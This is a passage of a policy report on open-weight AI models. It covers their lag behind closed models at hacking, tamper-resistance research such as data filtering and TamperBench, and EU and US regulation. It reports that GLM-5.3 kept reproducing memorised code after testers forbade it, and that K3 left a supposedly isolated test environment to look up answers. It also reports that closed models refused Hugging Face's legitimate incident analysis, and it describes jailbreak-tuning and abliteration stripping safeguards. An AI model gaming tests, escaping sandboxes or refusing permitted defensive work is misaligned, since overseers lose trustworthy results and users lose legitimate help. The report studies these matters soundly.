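lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on an index of general ability, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 by then. The lag gives the age of the closed model that an open model has matched, but it doesn't predict when an open model will match the newest one.

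Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain a similar number of points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, because progress is uneven and several companies take turns in the lead. Epoch published this estimate in May, so it doesn't include K3.

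AISI's separate study of hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them.

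CAISI (2026) similarly found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. An earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
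| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | best models since January 2026 | general | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking, simulated networks | just under 7 |

AISI's hacking lag is longer than Epoch's general lag, but the two can't be compared directly because the organisations used different tests and different open models. CAISI measured both general ability and hacking in GLM-5.2 and found a shorter lag on hacking.

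K3's result on The Last Ones gives a separate rough estimate of the lag. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. K3 went six steps further on average, so its closest match is probably Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Moonshot published K3's weights 172 days later, a lag of about 5.7 months. Using 16 July, when K3 first became available, shortens the lag to 5.3 months. The choice of comparison model changes the estimate much more. The lag would be eight months if K3 only matched Opus 4.5, and about three if it matched GPT-5.5.

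Small differences in score can have a similar effect. Moonshot reported DeepSWE scores of 67.5 for K3 and 67.0 for GPT-5.5. Treating these as equal gives a lag of about three months in programming. But under the formula, the closed model must score at least as high as K3, so K3 is compared with Fable 5 instead, and the lag falls to under two months. Half a point on one test should not change the estimate this much, so estimates that combine many tests are more trustworthy.

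### Newer open-weight models

K3 lost its lead in August, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.AI's own figure for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench was 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. K3 had scored 32.2% a month earlier, and although different teams ran the two tests, a 22-point rise is large.

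*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch, names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, estimates a shorter lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The difference matters because in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. Counting back from August, a four-month lag reaches April, while a lag of six to seven months reaches January or February. The two estimates therefore seem to disagree about whether open-weight models have caught up with those jumps.

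Anthropic's results support the shorter lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference that small could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has called for mandatory safety testing of capable models, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

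The security company Irregular found a wider gap on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

Irregular also found that memorised code can help models pass tests that use public code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 bug-finding runs that Irregular reviewed. The model kept reproducing such code after the testers had forbidden it. High scores on such tests may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds new flaws. Irregular has seen closed models reproduce memorised code too, so the comparison between open and closed models may be less distorted than the scores.

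K3 found another way around a test in August, by reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment and looking up the answers. Frontier Security, which ran the test, took this as a sign that K3 lacks guardrails. But Business Standard notes that the environment's outgoing connections had been left open and that K3 did not hack anyone.

The Israeli company A Security avoided the memory problem by building new web applications with planted flaws. In results published in November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models tested. GLM-5.3 found 86%, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But every model worked inside A Security's software and followed leads the company supplied, so the test measured only part of what an attacker has to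 do.

The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals on simulated company networks. DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the tasks, and Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. The models again had instructions to follow. Open-weight models seem nearly level with closed ones when someone else has divided up the work, but further behind when they have to plan a long attack themselves.

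### What a lag buys defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If a closed model can find a new class of flaw, defenders with access to it can check their own software for such flaws before attackers get an open-weight model that does the same. Outside computing, suppliers of dangerous materials could use the time to improve how they screen customers, and governments could test emergency plans.

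For a software flaw, the lag is long enough if

*f* + *r* + *u* < *L*

where *f* is the time it takes to find the flaw, *r* the time to write a repair, *u* the time until users install it, and *L* the lag. As an illustration, suppose a company finds a flaw in one month, repairs it in another and waits three months for its customers to update. With a lag of seven months, it finishes two months early. With a lag of four months, its customers are exposed for a month. The last step is often the slowest, so a better model for finding flaws may not help much.

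Some organisations can't use the time at all, such as a hospital with equipment that it can't update or switch off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Others can't access the most capable closed models, or find, as Hugging Face did, that their guardrails block defensive work. Politics can waste the time too. In June leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington was slowing the preparations.

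The lag also gives no protection against attacks that open-weight models can already carry out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so the useful measure here is the number of days between publishing a fix and delivering it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten that delay whatever happens to the gap between open and closed models.

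Nor does a lag protect anyone from criminals who misuse the closed models themselves, as the Claude Code extortionist did.

### Who can run or retrain the largest models

K3 is far too big for a home computer. Moonshot stores most of its weights in four bits (half a byte) each, so all 2.8 trillion take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is roughly 90 times the memory that the smaller gpt-oss model needs. K3 uses only a few of its weights at a time, but all of them must be readily accessible because each token may use different experts.

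Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators (processors made for AI) for efficiency, but does not call that number a minimum. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each, 64 would cost $256 an hour, or about $6,100 a day. The model's page on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a server with Nvidia B300 accelerators as compatible. A server with eight accelerators would cost $32 an hour at the same assumed price. It could serve far fewer people at once, but that may not matter to an attacker who is the only user.

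Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The shortage reflects how much computing power it takes to serve a large public, and is a poor guide to how much one criminal group would need.

Retraining is harder. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the training program keeps records of how each weight is changing. K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or 32 times the size of the finished model. Training a small add-on needs much less, and abliteration involves no further training. This difficulty also stops protecting the public once one well-equipped group publishes an altered copy, as Tse and colleagues warned.

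People who can't afford the machines can pay a hosting company for each request. Moonshot charges $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Opus models. Using a hosting company gives up some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to criminals. Someone who rents bare machines and installs the model reveals less, but has to know how to set it up and pay for idle time.

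Smaller models lower the hardware barrier further. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known browser flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's work and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched frontier models from at most a year earlier. If the largest open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, the need for expensive hardware adds at most another five to eight months before a home computer can run a model of similar ability. But Epoch's finding covers general ability, and the delay could be greater for long, unaided attacks.

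## Filtering training data and other attempts to make weights resist tampering

Expensive hardware delays the misuse of large open-weight models, but computers get cheaper and the weights stay available. A developer who wants longer-lasting protection has to build it into the weights before release. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo such a safeguard.

Safety training teaches a model to withhold knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so abliteration or a little fine-tuning makes that knowledge available again. A model trained without texts on how to make a virus spread more easily might still comply with a request for help, but its answer would probably be vague or wrong. To get a good answer, someone would need suitable texts and more training to teach it the subject.

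Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, which is called unlearning. This is much cheaper than repeating pretraining with different data, but according to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods, often within dozens of steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights).

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving dangerous texts out of pretraining makes a model more resistant to tampering. For the study, researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to biological threats.

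Their data contained hundreds of millions of documents, and checking them all with a large AI model would have taken too much computing, so they filtered the data in two stages. First, a simple program checked each document against a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A classifier, a small model trained to sort texts, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to be dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the main language model.

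The strictest version removed everything the word list caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of the documents there. The classifier therefore classified almost half of the final-phase documents that the word list caught as safe to keep, which suggests that the strict filter removed a lot of harmless science.

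Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% without knowing these facts by always choosing the longest of the four answers, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hid the options from the model and compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

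With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, but they caution that removing so much data could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

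### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, in up to 10,000 steps. They report that the models resisted this more than ten times better than models with other defences.

That figure compares how much hostile fine-tuning each defence can withstand. Earlier defences failed within several hundred steps. If one failed after 500 steps, a model that resisted for 10,000 would have lasted 20 times as long. The figure does not measure how much the filtering reduced the models' knowledge of biology, or how much more money a criminal would have to spend.

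The retraining was cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at the $4 per processor-hour assumed earlier for running K3. It used less than 0.06% as much text as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

They think finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous texts would probably be harder to obtain. This argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but weaker for a well-funded group, which would have to collect the material only once and could then publish the retrained model for everyone else.

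The attack may also not have been the strongest possible. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, cites evidence that earlier defences can be much less durable than claimed when the attacker chooses better training settings. *DETER* tunes its own attack first, then measures how much fine-tuning a protected model needs to match an unfiltered one. This is a better measure than a fixed number of steps because it shows what an attacker would have to do to cancel the protection completely.

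The difference between missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge was clearest when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could not have taught the models about biological threats, so the circuit-broken models must have had that knowledge in their weights all along.

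*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The filter reduced unwanted abilities as much as document filtering did, with less damage to useful ones, and was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

### When the user supplies the information

Filtering training data keeps knowledge out of the weights, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model answered well when it was given the abstract along with the question. A filtered model running as an agent with a web browser could look for such texts itself.

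A model adds little when the answer is in one public paper, because the user could read the paper without it. It may add more when the user can't understand the paper or needs to combine many papers. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of biology might also be worse at finding the right sources. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

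Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. The table shows how each defence performed alone.

| What the researchers did | Circuit breaking | Filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on harmless text | soon failed | held |
| Fine-tuned at length on hazardous biology | failed | largely held |
| Supplied the answer with the question | held | failed |
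| Fine-tuned on hazardous biology and supplied the answer | failed | failed |

The combination also failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the answer. Anyone who has the weights can do both.

They also tried teaching the models false biology, using altered versions of the hazardous documents. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

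### TamperBench's comparison of defences

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals more durable, but they have usually tested them under different conditions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the Waterloo and FAR.AI project that defeated the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, ran the same tests on many of these methods. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already hardened against tampering.

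The project used nine forms of tampering. Some fine-tuned the model on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards by accident, and others used openly harmful data. "Jailbreak-tuning" trains a model on harmful examples that use the tricks of jailbreak prompts. One method interfered with the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights.

A grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each combination of model and method, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. They set this limit because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%.

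All 21 models, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after the most effective attack, which was usually jailbreak-tuning. Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference to tamper resistance. Post-trained Qwen3 models resisted tampering somewhat better than their base versions, while post-trained Llama 3 models did slightly worse.

Hossain and colleagues then added seven published defences to three models themselves. None gave robust protection:

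- TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the average harmfulness of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left it within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models with post-training.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine did the most damage to the Llama models' general ability, cutting their test scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. After tampering, the harmfulness scores were still at least 0.70.

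TAR does slightly better, but the version its inventors published scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. Few people would want to use a model that had lost so much ability.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers had tuned the defence. Such a defence could protect a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without noticing a few harmful ones, but it would not stop someone who wants a harmful model and can choose all the training data.

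### From small models to large ones

Hossain and colleagues also tested larger models. After fine-tuning on harmful data, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to make refusals more durable. But the tests covered only two larger models and two forms of tampering, and K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. K3 is harder to retrain because it needs more machines, but that doesn't show that its safeguards are more resistant to tampering.

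High scores don't mean that a small model is dangerous, since a weak model can give a specific and convincing answer that doesn't work. The same loss of refusals matters more in a large model because more of its answers are likely to be right.

TamperBench did not test data filtering, where the effect of model size is less certain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that its method becomes more effective as models grow. But larger models learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues think these models might need more thorough filtering. A large model might also infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones that passed the filter.

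The details of the filter seem to matter too. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw little difference, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their word list caught. A well-known fact appears in many documents, so a model can probably still learn it from the half that remain. Developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to check such explanations.

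### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI applied filtering to a much larger model, and to hacking instead of biology. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that this material had got into the data for a middle phase of training and into the environments where the model practised tasks. Moonshot says it kept general programming material.

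On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model's score was about a tenth lower, and it missed twice as much of the test.

This is a modest obstacle for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, an attacker who tried twice would succeed at least once 96% of the time. In practice, the filtered model probably can't do some tasks however often it tries, and the filter may help more with those. The unfiltered model also scored close to the maximum, so a harder test might show that the filter has a larger effect.

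K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filter slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's models but did not reverse it. The company says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, a developer could meet this aim and still publish the most capable open-weight hacking model yet, as long as the best closed models were more capable.

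Nobody outside the company had verified these scores when the Indian Express reported them. UK AISI and CAISI chose their own tests when they evaluated K3 before its weights were released, but for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot chose both the test and the version used for comparison. The two scores also measure the model only as Moonshot trained it. To find out whether the filtering resists tampering, an outside evaluator would need to fine-tune the filtered model on hacking material and see how quickly it caught up with the unfiltered one.

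Checking what Moonshot removed is even harder because the training data is private. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove that it had left out certain data without publishing the rest. Casper and colleagues say these methods currently require far too much computing power to use on a large model.

### Whether hacking can be separated from programming

The facts that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out are specialised. Someone can know a great deal about ordinary biology without knowing which mutations help a flu virus spread through the air. Knowledge of hacking overlaps much more with what people need for useful work. A programmer has to understand how a flaw arises to repair it, and an attacker starts from the same understanding.

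*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which studies another way to control hazardous knowledge, gives some practical evidence of this overlap. In biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. For hacking, the researchers added more than 4,000 documents on computer security, because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind and the model would otherwise have refused too often.

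OpenAI's test of gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. The model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and tool use. A developer that fixes these weaknesses to improve a model's office work will also make the model better at hacking, even if the training data contains no hacking material. K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 fits this explanation, although Moonshot may have changed many other things.

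*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another developer's similar filter, which excluded collections of exploits, malware code and practical guides to attacks. The filtered model was still "competent but clearly bounded" at 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. Considerable ability can therefore remain after filtering, but the result does not show how much the filter removed.

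Filtering hacking data can still be worthwhile because it may remove knowledge of particular techniques and save defenders some time. But hacking data is easier to replace than dangerous biology data, because people openly publish software flaws and practice challenges, and OpenAI needed only 264 challenges to train its hacking version of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues treat the separation of offensive from defensive skill as an open question, and the evidence so far suggests that separating them will be much harder than removing knowledge of a branch of virology.

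### Unsolved technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, including separating skills and determining whether tamper resistance can ever be a meaningful barrier. They estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of finding suitable data adds to that time and cost.

Filters also have to work in many languages, and on images and video as well as text. An English word list will miss a dangerous document in Korean. A developer may discover only at the end of pretraining that the filter let too much through, and may then have to train the model again.

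Casper and colleagues suggest that unlearning might last longer if developers applied it during pretraining, while the model is still acquiring knowledge. *DETER* takes this approach, and cites other researchers' finding that intervening earlier generally makes a model more robust to later fine-tuning. No defence yet both stops a model from using harmful information supplied to it and survives tampering.

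Progress is hard to judge because developers publish little about this work. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None of the documentation mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering. The other developers may have done such work without publishing it.

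### Why filtering cannot prevent harmful aims

Even if a filter perfectly removed biology and hacking from the training data, someone could still train the model to lie, defraud or harass, because these aims don't depend on rare facts. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered versions of one such model, the filtered versions did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better.

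They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with crime. This hypothesis is based on only a few studies, but it agrees with the experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice was enough to make it suggest robbing a bank.

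The knowledge a model needs to pursue a harmful aim is also too widespread to remove. A model learns what deception is from novels, history and court reports, and it needs that knowledge to warn someone about a scam. Even if a developer removed it all, an attacker could restore some by fine-tuning the downloaded model on data of their choice. The abilities that make the model useful to an honest business, such as writing persuasively and working through a long task, would then serve the harmful aim equally well. CopyCop's operators, for example, needed a model that could rewrite the news, so filtering out virology or malware data would not have hindered them.

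## Who may release, host and restrict open weights

No technical safeguard yet survives a determined attacker who has the weights, so much now depends on who may publish them and who is held responsible for the consequences. This became a public dispute in the United States in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models shortly after Kimi K3 was released. The options included sanctions on Chinese companies accused of improper distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

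On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories at its launch, and PPC Land counted 77 a few days later. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the total had reached 235 by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post the company published.

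### The letter and the reply

| Issue | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and open release lets many teams find and fix flaws | Attackers may well gain more than defenders, especially in biology |
| Concentration of power | A few closed models create single points of failure | The main danger is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, open or closed |
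| Competition | Open weights lower costs and keep customers from being tied to one supplier | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Irreversibility | Developers lose control of published weights, but a ban is the wrong response | Nobody can withdraw published weights, and capable models should pass safety tests first |

Neither side wanted a ban. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

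The companies and Amodei disagreed about what should happen before a release. The companies want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. The companies' standard is hard to reconcile with their own admission that a release is irreversible. If regulators wait until a model has demonstrably caused harm, the protection can only apply to later models. Tests can also miss a danger or go out of date, as OpenAI's cybersecurity results for gpt-oss did within a year, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

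He argues that attack is faster than defence in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he says, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. His claim is about future models, since nobody has shown that a current open-weight model can do this. But because biological defence is so slow, a good defensive record in software, which can be patched overnight, wouldn't settle the question for biology.

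In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). This is the best recent evidence for the companies' worry about concentration, because a foreign company that had built its business on Fable could lose access through no fault of its own. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working. But a government that found a serious flaw in an open-weight model could not have stopped its distribution this way, and Amodei doesn't want to give up that ability.

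Companies on both sides stood to gain from their positions. Nvidia signed the letter, and The State of AI points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy many more chips than a few closed providers. Microsoft sells access to closed models and also hosts open ones. Anthropic sells closed models, and The Next Web quotes a critic who attributed the company's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy". Amodei replied that protection from competition had never been his goal. But he supports tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, both of which would slow some of Anthropic's rivals.

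OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed the letter the following weekend. A company can hold both views, because the letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and opposes only prohibition. Signing was also easy, because the letter commits nobody to anything.

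### How far the Hugging Face case supports open weights

The defensive argument has one well-documented case, which Hugging Face describes in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After the break-in of July 2026, its staff wanted a language model to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the closed models' guardrails blocked. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

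This is good evidence that a capable open-weight model can help a defender in an emergency. Running the model privately also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside Hugging Face. The provider of a closed model could have relaxed its guardrails for Hugging Face, but the company would still have had to send the data to the provider.

The case doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, so only the defenders used open weights, and they used them to investigate the break-in rather than prevent it. This is also a single incident, described by a company whose business depends on open models.

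There are other remedies for a guardrail that blocks legitimate work. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded from the incident that American developers should stop limiting tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Anthropic prefers to give vetted organisations access, as it does with its cyber models in Project Glasswing. That could have helped Hugging Face if it had already been approved, but a small company that has just discovered an intrusion may not have time to apply. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own, more cautious account, the company recommends having a model vetted and ready before an incident, and adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

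### The European rules

The European Union has the most developed law on the subject. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers who publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare a separate information package for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use, for example, doesn't qualify for the exemption.

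The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model like K3, which uses about 104 billion parameters per token, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. The developer then has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open.

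Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A small model distilled from a large one can be far more capable than the computing power used to train it suggests. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold. Some duties are also poorly suited to published weights. Protecting a file against theft is pointless once anyone can download it, and a developer may never hear about an incident on a private machine. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) therefore argues that open-weight models need a different approach to regulation from closed ones.

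The Act's treatment of altered models leaves a larger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration uses almost none, and O'Brien and colleagues' retraining on hazardous biology used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training. The rule sensibly spares a small firm that adapts a model for customer service from a large developer's obligations. But it also means that people who remove a model's safeguards or retrain it for harm will hardly ever count as developers under the Act, though other laws may still apply to what they do.

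The original developer has to address the risks of an open-weight model before releasing it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to later users because models are so difficult to monitor after release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters named Article 93 as the earliest plausible trigger for a government restriction on a release. The power is strong against a closed service, but it has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

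### American proposals

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It found too little evidence at the time to justify restrictions, but advised officials to collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Biden had requested the agency's study in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

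The federal government still had no general power over open-weight releases at the start of December 2026. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of hacking ability, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*. In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block an unsafe release, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have, according to Stan (2026) in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*.

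In the House, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add more incident reporting and audits, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would override only state laws that are less strict. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the new Congress will probably decide what becomes of these proposals.

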